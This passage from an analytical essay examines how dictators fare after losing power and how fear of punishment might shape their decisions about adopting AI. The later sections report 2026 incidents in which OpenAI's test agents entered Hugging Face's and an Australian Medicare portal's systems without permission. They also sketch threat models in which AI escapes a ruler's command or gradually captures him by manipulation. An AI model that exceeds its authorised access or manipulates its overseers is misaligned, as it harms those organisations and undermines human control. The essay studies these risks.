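A ruler who dies of natural causes in office never faces the harsh penalties. Sudduth and Bell count 53 such deaths among their 773 autocrats. They list only 709 exits because some of the rulers were still in power, so natural deaths make up about 7% of exits. Excluding the 93 leaders they regard as placeholders would raise the figure to almost 9% if all 93 left office in other ways.

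Counting rulers in this way understates the chance for someone already established. According to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, the 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012 had ruled for an average of 16 years, against seven for those who left in other ways. Rulers who die in power therefore fill a larger share of the years than of the list. With a 7.5% share of exits, their share of all years of autocratic rule would be

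(0.075 × 16) ÷ (0.075 × 16 + 0.925 × 7) ≈ 0.16.

On a typical day, roughly one sitting autocrat in six would be on course to die in office. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate combines two datasets with somewhat different lists of autocrats. The chance is higher for old personalist rulers. In Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher interviewed about Russia described death in office as the main way such rulers leave once they have lasted 20 years, as Putin had.

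Sudduth and Bell's count can also be compared with the previous section's estimate that 38% to 45% of nondemocratic leaders left irregularly. Excluding natural deaths, 38% to 41% of the autocrats they counted lost power involuntarily, depending on whether impeachment and other legal removals are included. Most of the rest resigned or handed over power voluntarily.

Regimes also tend to survive when a ruler dies in office. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that the ruling group was still in power a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other changes of leader. Coups followed in 6% of cases, compared with 32%. When the ruler died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions. A party's senior members can thus expect to remain in power after their leader dies, which is one reason their interests in a risky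 AI project may differ from his.

### China, Russia, North Korea and the Gulf

These states have large security services, and some have the money or engineers to adopt advanced AI early. Their own histories might be a better guide than a worldwide average. The table counts completed periods of rule by whoever held effective power, so it includes Deng Xiaoping but not the party secretaries who served under him. It also leaves out Georgy Malenkov, who shared power briefly after Stalin, and Dmitry Medvedev, who was president while Putin kept control as prime minister.

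| States and period | Completed periods of rule | Died naturally in power | Left without exile or prison | Lived abroad after removal | Killed in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, since 1949 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union and Russia, since 1922 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| North Korea, since 1948 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six Gulf monarchies, since 1950 or later independence | 20 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
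| Total | 35 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Three in five of these rulers died naturally in power, a far higher share than among autocrats generally. Of the 14 who left in some other way, five (36%) went abroad or died by violence. That share is close to the 41% for nondemocratic leaders as a whole, but all five were Gulf monarchs.

In China, Mao Zedong died in power in 1976. His successor, Hua Guofeng, lost the leadership to Deng Xiaoping within a few years but kept a seat on the party's Central Committee until 2002. Deng, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao all left office and stayed in the country. Officials below the top leader fared much worse. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in detention in 1969, and Zhao Ziyang, whom Deng removed as the party's general secretary in 1989, spent his last fifteen years under house arrest. Counting formal party heads as rulers would therefore add at least one severe punishment,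 Zhao's.

The Soviet record is similar. Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko died in power. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension, and Mikhail Gorbachev lived for three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. When Boris Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999, Putin signed a decree giving him immunity from prosecution, a small example of the negotiated exit. Baturo notes that Putin stayed in politics when his own term ran out and returned as president in 2012. The last Russian ruler killed by his successors was Nicholas II, whom the Bolsheviks shot in 1918. He had abdicated sixteen months earlier, so his execution would fall outside Archigos's one-year limit and he would count as imprisoned.

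Fear can endanger a secure ruler in other ways. *The ways dictators exit*, an essay in the newspaper The News, repeats the familiar account that when Stalin had a stroke in 1953, his subordinates hesitated to help him without orders.

Only two North Korean rulers have left power, and both died in office. Kim Il Sung died in 1994. Kim Jong Il died of a heart attack in December 2011 at the age of 69, according to the state television announcement quoted in Live Science's *Kim Jong-Il's Natural Death Typical for Dictators*. Sudduth and Bell use Kim Jong Un to illustrate that inheriting power is little proof of an heir's support, citing the purges and executions that followed his succession.

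Gulf rulers who lost power usually lost it to relatives. Faisal replaced his brother Saud in Saudi Arabia in 1964, and Qaboos replaced his father in Oman in 1970. In Qatar, a cousin deposed the emir in 1972 and a son deposed the next emir in 1995. All four deposed rulers lived abroad, and none of their successors killed them. *The Killing Game* predicts that rulers have a stronger motive to kill their predecessors where power stays within a dynasty. These cases run against that prediction, but four are too few to refute it. A nephew shot and killed one of the successors, Faisal, in 1975.

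China and Russia together provide only seven cases of rulers who left power alive, and none was exiled or imprisoned. Even if the true rate of punishment were 35%, seven unpunished exits in a row would happen about one time in twenty. These cases may also be a poor guide to what would happen to the current rulers. Jiang and Hu retired under a convention of limited terms that Xi Jinping has set aside, and Putin has governed longer than anyone since Stalin. Xi and Putin are both in their seventies, and their removal would probably not resemble a scheduled handover.

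### Two rulers whom foreign powers removed

Domestic opponents ousted Assad and Hasina. American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face drug charges, while his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Such cases were rare in the historical data. Foreign powers removed 24 of the autocrats in Sudduth and Bell's data, about 3% of all exits, and leaders removed by another state seldom died within a year. Two examples in two months may reflect American policy in 2026 more than the general danger of being an autocrat. They also have little to do with the risk that a ruler's own AI system will bring him down. If anything, a ruler who feared Maduro's fate might want better military AI sooner.

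These four falls also cannot show how often departing rulers are punished, because dramatic falls get more attention than quiet exits. For example, Nguyễn Phú Trọng, the head of Vietnam's Communist Party, died in office in July 2024. In Singapore, which strict definitions of democracy class as an autocracy because the governing party has never lost power, Lee Hsien Loong stepped down as prime minister in May 2024 and stayed in the cabinet.

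### Elected leaders in court

Several former elected leaders have gone to prison or into custody. In South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Jair Bolsonaro in September 2025 to more than 27 years for plotting a coup after he lost an election. That same month, a Paris court convicted Nicolas Sarkozy of conspiring to obtain Libyan money for his campaign, and he spent about three weeks in prison before his release pending appeal. Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 on an International Criminal Court warrant over killings in his anti-drug campaign, and sent him to The Hague.

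Four prominent cases do not show that the penalty for elected leaders is rising. A raw count of prosecuted former leaders would not show this either, since there are more democracies than there were fifty years ago and so more former elected leaders to prosecute. A better measure would be the share of departing leaders whom courts jail within, say, ten years. Archigos would miss most of any increase because it covers only the first year after a leader loses office. Of the four, only Yoon was in custody by then. Bolsonaro and Duterte had been out of office for more than two years when they were jailed, and Sarkozy for thirteen. A longer window would raise the figure for elected leaders, but it would also raise the figure for autocrats, as Álvarez's imprisonment shows.

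Even if the two totals converged, the dangers behind them would differ. A defendant in a democratic court has lawyers, appeals and usually years of warning, and South Korea has not carried out an execution since 1997. Courts also punish particular acts. Yoon and Bolsonaro went on trial for trying to keep power illegally, and a prime minister can avoid that charge by leaving when she loses. If she approved an AI system that failed, she would more likely face an election or an inquiry than prison, unless she broke the law in approving it or covered up the failure. An ousted autocrat can also face a court, but the people who overthrow him may kill him because they fear what he will do next, and he cannot prove that he won't do it.

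## Does the threat of punishment make leaders more cautious or more reckless?

A ruler who expects exile, prison or death after losing power has a strong reason to keep it, but whether this makes him careful depends on how secure he is. A risky project is more likely to hurt him than help him if his position is safe, but it may be his best hope if he is about to fall. Political scientists have studied how rulers respond to this threat mainly through decisions about war, which a few people at the top usually make and which leave a long historical record. Nobody has comparable data on rulers and AI, so decisions about war are the closest evidence on whether endangered rulers hold back.

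### How one penalty can support opposite choices

Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, describe an argument for each answer. The political scientist Randolph Siverson argued that leaders choose policies they think will succeed because they expect to lose office over a failed war. George Downs and David Rocke developed the opposing theory, gambling for resurrection, in a 1994 article. A leader who already expects to lose power soon would be little worse off after a defeat than if he had kept the peace, while victory might save him. Political scientists call this truncated punishment because failure adds little to the penalty he already expects.

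Suppose that a president has a 90% chance of falling this year if he stays at peace. He could attack a neighbor, with a 20% chance of winning. Victory would cut his chance of falling to 10%, and defeat would make his fall certain. If he attacks, his chance of falling is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 100% = 82%.

He does better by attacking, although he will probably lose the war. Another president, who has only a 10% chance of losing power if he stays at peace, would raise that risk to 82% with the same attack, so he should not attack.

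A harsher penalty for losing office makes the doomed president more eager to attack and the safe one more reluctant. Let V again be the value of staying in office and P the penalty for losing it, so that a ruler who falls loses V + P. The doomed president gains 0.08 × (V + P) by attacking, and the safe one loses 0.72 × (V + P), so a larger P increases both amounts. Predicting what a ruler will do therefore requires knowing how likely he thinks he is to fall if he does nothing, as well as how brutally his country treats ousted rulers.

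The example assumes that a lost war would bring the doomed president no worse a fate than an ordinary coup. Suppose instead that defeat would add a further penalty E, perhaps because his officers would shoot him rather than exile him. The attack now pays only if

0.8 × E < 0.08 × (V + P),

which means that E must be less than a tenth of what he loses by falling. A fairly small extra penalty removes the temptation, because he would probably have to pay it. Truncated punishment therefore applies fully only to leaders who already expect something close to the worst. Exile is a commoner fate than death even after a forced removal, and a ruler who expects it still has his life to lose.

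### Why Germany and Russia fought on

Goemans used this kind of reasoning to explain the length of the First World War in his book *War and Punishment* (2000). He later summarized his argument by saying that a theory in which leaders care only about keeping office cannot explain why governments kept fighting for four years, but that the fate leaders expected after office explains why those in Germany and Russia continued a war they realized they were losing.

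The book's explanation depends on the type of government. Elected leaders who make a disappointing peace may lose office, but they can usually expect no further punishment. A thoroughly repressive dictator may keep power after a modest defeat by suppressing anyone who complains. Goemans argued that imperial Germany and Russia fell between these types. Their rulers had excluded and repressed enough people to make dangerous enemies, but could not count on repression to save them after a disappointing peace. They faced much the same punishment for a modest defeat as for a total one, so bad news from the front gave them less reason to settle than it would have given leaders who could survive a compromise.

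Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917 fits this account. Its leaders went ahead although they knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war. The gamble failed, and Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918. Nicholas II of Russia had lost his throne the year before.

But Britain and France also fought for four years, and their leaders had little reason to fear prison or execution, so a long war is not by itself evidence that rulers feared punishment. German leaders could also point to real successes, including Russia's withdrawal from the war in March 1918. The two cases illustrate the theory well, but they cannot show how often leaders behave this way.

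### Why an endangered ruler may refuse to give ground

Debs and Goemans also modeled how the fates of ousted leaders affect bargaining between countries. In their model, a leader's payoff rises with his chance of staying in office, and it rises faster the worse off he would be out of office. They concluded that leaders concede more when the result of a dispute has less effect on their chance of staying in office and when losing office is less painful.

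A simplified version shows why. Two countries dispute a territory, and *x* is the share that the leader's country keeps. His chance of staying in office is *a* + *bx*, where *b* measures how strongly his survival depends on the result. The gap between holding office and losing it is V + P, so his payoff is

*x* + (*a* + *bx*)(V + P) − P.

If he gives up a small share *d* of the territory, he loses *d* itself and also becomes less likely to stay in office. The total cost to him is *d* × [1 + *b*(V + P)]. Now suppose that war would on average leave him the same share as he has before any concession, but would cost him *c* in destruction. He will accept a peaceful settlement as long as the concession costs him no more than the war, so the most he will give up is

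*c* ÷ [1 + *b*(V + P)].

If *c* = 0.12, an elected leader whose survival depends little on the dispute and who faces a mild retirement might have a *b*(V + P) of 0.2, and she would give up as much as 10% of the territory to avoid war. An autocrat might have a *b*(V + P) of 2, and he would give up at most 4%. Two such autocrats have much less room for a deal than two such elected leaders. Some room always remains, so the penalty does not cause war by itself, but it makes negotiators more likely to miss a settlement when they misjudge each other.

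This mechanism differs from gambling for resurrection because the autocrat need not be close to losing power. Even a fairly secure autocrat may refuse a small concession, because ouster would be so bad for him that a slightly higher risk of it matters. Whether personal danger makes him cautious therefore depends on which course threatens his hold on power, and in this model it is the peaceful one.

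To test the model's assumptions, Debs and Goemans estimated how war outcomes affect the hazard of losing office, which is the rate at which leaders still in power lose it. They used 9,424 observations on 1,860 leaders. The estimates imply that, for nondemocratic leaders, defeat in war multiplied the hazard by about 2.3 (a coefficient of 0.843 on the model's logarithmic scale), while victory reduced it by about 93% (a coefficient of −2.595). Neither outcome had a statistically significant effect on the hazard for democratic leaders.

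The evidence that autocrats and elected leaders differ is weaker than these results suggest. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when both respond in much the same way, especially if few leaders in one group lost wars. The joint test of the difference gave a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if the groups did not differ, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Political scientists usually want one in twenty or less. The results are stronger evidence that autocrats are punished for losing wars than that they are punished more than elected leaders are.

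### Starting a conflict to stay in power

Goemans used his separate estimates of regular and irregular removal to test whether conflict protects leaders against coups in particular. He argued that starting a conflict gives a ruler a chance to deal with plotters by sending them to the front. Starting a conflict was associated with a hazard of irregular removal about 65% lower than at peace (coefficient −1.053). The effect on regular removal was smaller and only weakly significant. In separate analyses by type of government, starting a conflict reduced the risk of irregular removal for leaders of autocracies and mixed regimes but not democracies.

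Defeat in war had a larger, opposite effect on irregular removal, with a coefficient of 2.096, and no significant effect on regular removal. (One sentence in the article says defeat lowers the risk, but the estimates and the rest of the discussion indicate that defeat raises it.) Goemans suggests that defeat convinces people that the ruler is incompetent and makes each plotter more confident that others will join him. Officers who fought badly may also launch a coup to save their own careers, which he calls a gamble for resurrection. After Turkey defeated Greece in 1922, for example, Greek officers forced out King Constantine I and shot several of his former ministers.

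Goemans used the estimates to compare leaders who started a conflict in their first year with leaders who stayed at peace. The figures below, converted from his results, show the chance of irregular removal for autocrats who had seized power irregularly.

| First year in office | Removed irregularly within one year | Removed irregularly within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at peace | 9% | 21% |
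| Started a crisis and won | 1% | 12% |
| Started a crisis, with a draw | 2% | 13% |
| Started a crisis and lost | 8% | 24% |
| Started a war and won | 1% | 10% |
| Started a war, with a draw | 1% | 10% |
| Started a war and lost | 24% | 43% |

If these figures measured cause and effect, an autocrat who had seized power would lower his risk over five years by starting a crisis, as long as his chance of losing it were below about three in four. For a war, the limit would be about one in three. A reckless ruler might accept much worse odds than a country should, but he would still have something to lose, since losing a war roughly doubles his risk.

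Goemans concludes in a footnote that the result refutes Downs and Rocke, who assumed that defeat would leave a gambling leader no worse off, but that goes too far. The estimate describes an average autocrat of this kind, whose chance of irregular removal is 21% at peace and could still rise a lot, whereas their theory concerns a ruler whose chance is already 80% or 90%. Elsewhere in the article, Goemans accepts that punishment is truncated for leaders who fear irregular removal and that a gamble for survival might be worth it to them.

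He illustrates the motive with Idi Amin of Uganda. In 1978 the economy was collapsing and the army that kept Amin in power was restless. Amin began purging his inner circle, including his vice-president and army commander, General Mustafa Adrisi, who was hurt in a suspicious car crash. Adrisi's supporters in two regiments revolted, and when loyal troops put down the revolt, survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent soldiers after them, which began the war. His exiled predecessor, Milton Obote, called the invasion "a desperate measure to extricate Amin" from his failed plots against his own army. Tanzanian troops who retook the border area found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting, and concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left them to look like battle deaths.

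Amin's gamble failed. Tanzanian forces took Kampala in April 1979, and he fled abroad, eventually to Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003. His case fits the theory about as well as any, but his choice of a stronger opponent also shows how poor a threatened ruler's judgment can be. Someone weighing probabilities would hardly carry out a purge that provokes a revolt.

### Insecure leaders who avoid conflict

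Other evidence points toward caution. Chiozza and Goemans tested whether leaders who were likely to lose office started more international crises. After dropping cases with missing information, they had 7,776 yearly observations on 1,364 leaders from 1919 to 1992.

A leader's risk of losing office can affect his decision to start a crisis, and a crisis can change that risk, so simply comparing the two would mislead. The researchers first predicted each leader's yearly risk of losing office, and his tendency to start a crisis, from facts such as the country's type of government, economic growth and past conflicts. They then used the predictions to estimate how each affected the other. To separate the two effects, they needed some facts that directly influence only the risk and others that directly influence only the tendency. They assumed, for instance, that a leader's age affects his risk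 of losing office but not his willingness to start a crisis, and that the number of borders his country has affects his willingness but not his risk.

In any year, an average leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as leaders with a high risk. Chiozza and Goemans therefore rejected both gambling for resurrection and the related idea that leaders start conflicts to rally the public behind them. They did find, as the gambling theory assumes, that leaders who won a conflict were less likely to lose office.

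Democratic leaders started about half as many crises as autocrats, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for democratic leaders' higher risk of losing office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson had earlier proposed one explanation, that secure leaders are more willing to risk failure because they can survive it. If this is right, a dictator with weak rivals might take chances with AI.

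The estimates rely on the doubtful assumption that a leader's age affects conflict only through job security. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam later found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. If age affects conflict directly, the two-step method may attribute part of age's effect to job security. Chiozza and Goemans also estimated one effect of insecurity for all types of government, so their results cannot show whether insecurity affects an autocrat who fears his officers differently from a prime minister who fears the voters.

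That difference may explain much of the disagreement. Their measure covers every way of losing office, and most leaders lose office by the rules. A leader with a high measured risk is therefore usually someone like a prime minister facing an election. She can expect an income and a comfortable retirement, and losing a war could ruin both. A general who expects to die in a coup has no such retirement to protect.

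Chiozza and Goemans took up this distinction in their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), whereas their earlier article had treated insecurity as one thing. They argued that leaders who expect to leave by the rules have little to gain and much to lose from conflict, and that the reverse is true of leaders who expect forcible removal. They reported support for this in more than eighty years of international conflict, and they also examined Central American leaders between 1848 and 1918. Their finding about leaders who expect to leave by the rules resembles the caution in the argument about AI, except that here the cautious leaders are the ones with safe retirements.

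### Who takes the blame

All these studies group leaders by type of government, but people do not hold every leader responsible for a lost war. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if he presided over the start of a war, or came to power during it with political ties to someone who had. She argues that culpability affects how a leader tries to end the war and whether people at home punish him for losing it. Unlike a leader who began the war, a new president from the opposition can make peace and blame his predecessor.

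Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, combined culpability with vulnerability, meaning whether a country's institutions allow others to remove the leader. Vulnerability varies greatly among autocracies. War outcomes affected how long culpable democratic leaders and culpable, vulnerable autocrats stayed in power, but not how long less vulnerable autocrats did, even those who had started the war.

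This complicates Debs and Goemans's results, because their nondemocratic average combines party leaders whom a committee can dismiss with dictators whom nobody can. It also complicates the argument about AI, because a personalist ruler may face the harshest fate if he loses power, but a failure may do little to raise his chance of losing it. The head of a junta or a party may face a milder fate but have more reason to worry about each failure, because it is more likely to lead to his removal.

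In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco recommends studying individual leaders instead of sorting them by regime. For AI, this would mean asking who ordered the system, whether others know who ordered it, and who could remove that person.

Blame can also change how leaders behave after a decision goes wrong. In a dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok compared culpable leaders with others, on both the government and rebel sides. Wars under culpable leaders were less likely to end or to produce concessions, and more likely to end in an extreme outcome when they did. Culpable leaders were also more likely to be punished after their side fought badly. They therefore had reason to be reluctant to settle, although their reluctance probably prolonged many wars.

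A ruler who had publicly championed an AI system might behave similarly. Before launch, the prospect of blame would give him a reason to insist on tests and a way to shut the system down. Once the system began to fail, shutting it down would amount to admitting responsibility, so he might prefer to keep it running and hope engineers could repair it. A successor could switch it off with little political risk. The leader with the most reason to be careful before launch may therefore be the least willing to shut down a failing system. This is an analogy from civil war, and no study has tested it for technology.

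It is less clear whether leaders take the blame while a war is still going on. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, notes that nearly a quarter of coup attempts since 1950 took place during civil wars, but that researchers know very little about how leaders are punished while wars continue. Most of the evidence on punishment therefore comes from leaders whose failures had already become plain.

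### Does conflict protect rulers, or do protected rulers fight?

Leaders who start conflicts face less risk of coups, but the low risk may be a cause of the conflicts rather than a result, which would not support the gambling theory. A ruler might start a war only when he is already sure of his army's loyalty. The earlier finding that secure leaders start more crises fits this explanation. Goemans also acknowledges the opposite possibility, that leaders who fear a coup may choose the conflicts that help them most. In that case, their lower coup risk would exaggerate how much starting a conflict would help other leaders. He did not estimate a model that accounts for these choices, which would need at least three linked equations.

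The effect of defeat is easier to believe, since coups often follow defeats within months and a plausible mechanism connects them. But factions within the army may explain some of the correlation. A divided army is likely both to lose wars and to mount coups, so its ruler would be in danger even without a war.

Goemans checked one consequence of leaders choosing wars carefully. If leaders avoided every war that might get them killed, most defeats should have happened to leaders who could survive them, and defeat would have little visible effect on coups. He found that defeat had a strong effect on them. Some leaders therefore either misjudged their wars badly or accepted a risk of ruin, and the data don't show which. Either explanation is awkward for the argument about AI, which requires rulers to foresee a personal danger and avoid it.

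Earlier studies disagree about how war itself affects a leader's hold on office. Chiozza and Goemans describe a study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues of 588 leaders in Europe, the United States and Canada between 1920 and 1992. It associated fighting a war with one of the largest reductions in a democratic leader's risk of losing office, and with a statistically insignificant increase for nondemocratic leaders. Debs and Goemans found no significant effect of victory or defeat on democratic leaders. The studies differ in countries, periods and definitions, so neither result disproves the other, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat any single coefficient as a measure of how rulers respond to risk.

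### How far adopting AI resembles starting a war

A war usually has a result that everyone can see. When an army surrenders, every officer in the capital learns of it on the same day, which helps plotters act together. An AI system can fail without anybody outside the interior ministry noticing. If it jails loyal officers by mistake, the president may take the arrests as proof that it works. A hidden failure is less likely to lead to a coup, so fear of a coup gives the ruler less reason to prevent it. A spectacular failure, such as drones attacking a crowd, would be more like a lost battle. But because an AI failure doesn't involve an opponent as a war does, the ruler would find it harder to blame a foreign enemy, unless he could plausibly claim sabotage.

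In one respect, an AI system for internal security would be a better gamble for a ruler than a war. A war may protect a ruler by sending potential plotters to the front, but that protection ends when the troops come home. Software that reads officers' messages could work against plotters every day.

Governments can also adopt technology in stages. A leader can try a surveillance system in one province for a year and keep human officers in charge elsewhere, whereas he cannot easily test an invasion on a small scale. Such trials would let even a frightened ruler be careful without giving up much. But a system that behaves well in a small trial may still behave badly once it controls something worth taking, which limits what rulers can learn from trials. Rulers can also base their guesses about defeat on centuries of wars, but they have no comparable record for AI.

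Refusing a system would rarely look like the concession in the model of Debs and Goemans. Few citizens would know that their president had turned down an automated guard force, and fewer would hold it against him. Refusing a system meant for use against a rival state is different. If a neighbor had visibly adopted military AI and the president's generals thought their own country was falling behind, they could see his refusal as giving ground and remove him for it. The danger to him would then push him toward deploying the system, even if his position had been secure before.

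Whether a threatened ruler can gamble on AI also depends on how much time he has. Amin could send troops over the border within days, but a ruler who learns in June that his officers plan to move in July cannot buy, test and install a new AI system before they do. Gambling on a new system makes sense only if he sees the danger long in advance. A ruler who already has a system, however, can give it more power with a single order. The president who kept a human crew beside the palace drones, with a switch to ground them, might send the crew home in the week he stopped trusting its members.

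## Which AI failures would cost a ruler office, freedom or life?

AI failures fall into four kinds, based on what happens to the ruler. A contained incident causes damage or embarrassment, but officials can stop the system and the government carries on. A regime-ending failure removes the ruler from office but leaves the country intact, for example when the palace drones stop obeying him or a rival takes command of them. Under gradual capture, the ruler keeps his title while an AI system makes the decisions. A universal catastrophe kills both leaders and citizens.

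The record of ousted leaders is mainly relevant to AI failures that end the regime, because only these reliably remove the ruler and leave a successor who may want to punish him.

### Contained incidents

Two contained incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents. In July, some of them got into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. In September, the Australian government announced that in June another agent had got into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without permission.

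In the United States, the consequences fell on the company, OpenAI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, did not sue but asked OpenAI to publish a complete record of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blamed choices by OpenAI that had presumably reached its chief executive, Sam Altman. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after noticing what the agents were doing, and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*).

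Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, and he said Altman had declined to testify. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission. The group did not seek damages, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

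Australian politicians were also angry mainly with OpenAI, which had waited until 10 September to tell the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that Australia had voiced its "extreme concern" to Altman and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that a taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, reassured the public that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

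OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the government is considering making companies report them. The affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

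No head of government appears to have been in danger over either incident. The Medicare breach came closest to Albanese in November, when a minister released emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to trace how the news took nine days to get from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office. Such a delay is awkward for a government, but prime ministers seldom resign over one.

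An autocrat would probably have suffered even less. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Australian officials hoped to control the timing, and one told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the breach himself within a week. A ruler who controls the press could have stayed silent for years if the company had cooperated, and could have sacked a minister if the story leaked. Contained incidents therefore threaten an elected leader slightly more than an autocrat, though she can usually expect nothing worse than a month of criticism in parliament.

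These two cases may understate the political danger, because neither government had chosen to use the agents. Leaders can lose office over systems that their own officials run. In January 2021 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet after tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later, governed until 2024 and then became secretary general of NATO. The algorithm was unreliable in ordinary ways and officials were harsh, but nobody lost control of the system. Still, the case shows how little an elected leader may suffer personally when a failed system brings down the government.

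### Regime-ending failures

An autocrat is much worse off than an elected leader if an AI failure destroys his authority and people then remove him in the way that is usual in his country. Suppose that the same disaster brings down one elected leader and one autocrat. She has a 10% chance of leaving by force, and he has a 70% chance. At the rates of punishment that Goemans found for regular and irregular exits, her chance of exile, prison or death is

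0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 80% ≈ 15%,

and his is

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 80% ≈ 58%.

The shares of forced exits in this example are invented, but they illustrate a difference between the two leaders' situations. Both presided over the same disaster, but one country has no peaceful way to remove its leader.

The difference between elected leaders and dictators mostly disappears if the failure is itself a seizure of power. Suppose an interior minister takes command of the drones guarding an elected president and uses them to overthrow her. Her successor then has the same reason to fear her return as he would have to fear a deposed dictator's. Coup-makers may treat elected leaders somewhat more gently, but the 93% of democratic leaders who go unpunished mostly lost elections or retired, so that figure is a poor guide to her fate after a coup.

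Such a seizure is less likely under an elected president than under a personalist ruler. The president can usually rely on a guard service that answers to the law, and on courts and voters who would oppose a minister who seized power, so she has less need to depend on one system for her safety. A personalist ruler has weakened the institutions that might have stopped the minister. If he then replaces his guards with drones, whoever commands the drones can remove him without persuading anyone else to join the plot.

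An AI system that nobody commands could endanger a ruler in two ways. If his drones stopped working during a mutiny, the mutineers would decide his fate, and past coups would be a fair guide to it. If the drones kept flying and attacked anyone who came near, no human would take his place, so past coups would not help predict what happened to him.

Part of this danger has already contributed to one ruler's death, though the system involved did not act on its own. Israel had reportedly used Tehran's traffic cameras for years to follow Ali Khamenei's bodyguards before the strike that killed him in February 2026. Rowe's *Mossad 'hacked every traffic camera in Tehran'* relays this from the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. Iran is thought to have used the same cameras to find protesters, according to Investor.bg's *Хакнати пътни камери са позволили наблюдение и локализация на Али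 Хаменей*, so a system used for repression also helped to kill the ruler it protected. The cameras may not have been decisive, since the same account mentions that the CIA had a separate source.

The case is a much stronger warning about surveillance than about uncontrollable AI. The cameras worked as their operators intended while an enemy also used them, so a ruler who learned from the case would ask for better protection against intruders. The warning also doesn't depend on what happens to leaders after they leave office, because Khamenei was still in office when a foreign state killed him in war, and that state could try the same against an elected leader. According to Meduza's *После убийства Хаменеи российские спецслужбы отключили систему наблюдения, созданную для охраны Путина* (2026), Iran broke into Israeli cameras too, but got little from them because it lacked the software to process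 the footage.

### Gradual capture

Harari thinks AI is most likely to take power without a visible failure. He calls this an algorithmic takeover and considers it far more likely than a robot rebellion, and far easier in an authoritarian state than in a democracy. He thinks the only remaining requirement is that the people at the top trust the algorithm enough.

Harari describes a dictatorship as a system in which information flows to one hub and all the orders come from there, so whoever controls the person at the hub controls the country. In a democracy, companies, courts, associations and local governments make most decisions without asking the capital. Eunuchs, concubines and counsellors learned to manage suspicious Chinese emperors and sultans, and Harari expects that manipulating a paranoid ruler would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI system. In *Nexus*, as quoted in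 SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

He adds that a dictator's usual method of control would fail with AI. As Robinson puts it in the review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Rulers keep human subordinates in line by threatening them and their families, but software has neither a body nor a family.

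A ruler cannot frighten software, but one who understood its faults would not need to. Dictators rely on fear because they can't directly change what a general wants, whereas engineers can retrain software, restrict what it can do or delete it. The ruler could still frighten the engineers, which may be worse for him than having no power over them at all. An engineer who expects prison for reporting a fault has a good reason to hide it, and the ruler would then be the last to learn that his system had begun to act differently.

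The system that ranks officers by likely disloyalty might capture the president gradually. The rankings are good at first, and he acts on them. After a few years he no longer meets many officers, because it seems dangerous to meet those the system ranks as likely disloyal. When a general doubts the rankings, the data make him look as if he is hiding something, and the president dismisses him. The system shapes what the president sees and which choices he considers, until he is approving decisions he could no longer make without it. This can happen even if nobody gave the system a goal of ruling the country.

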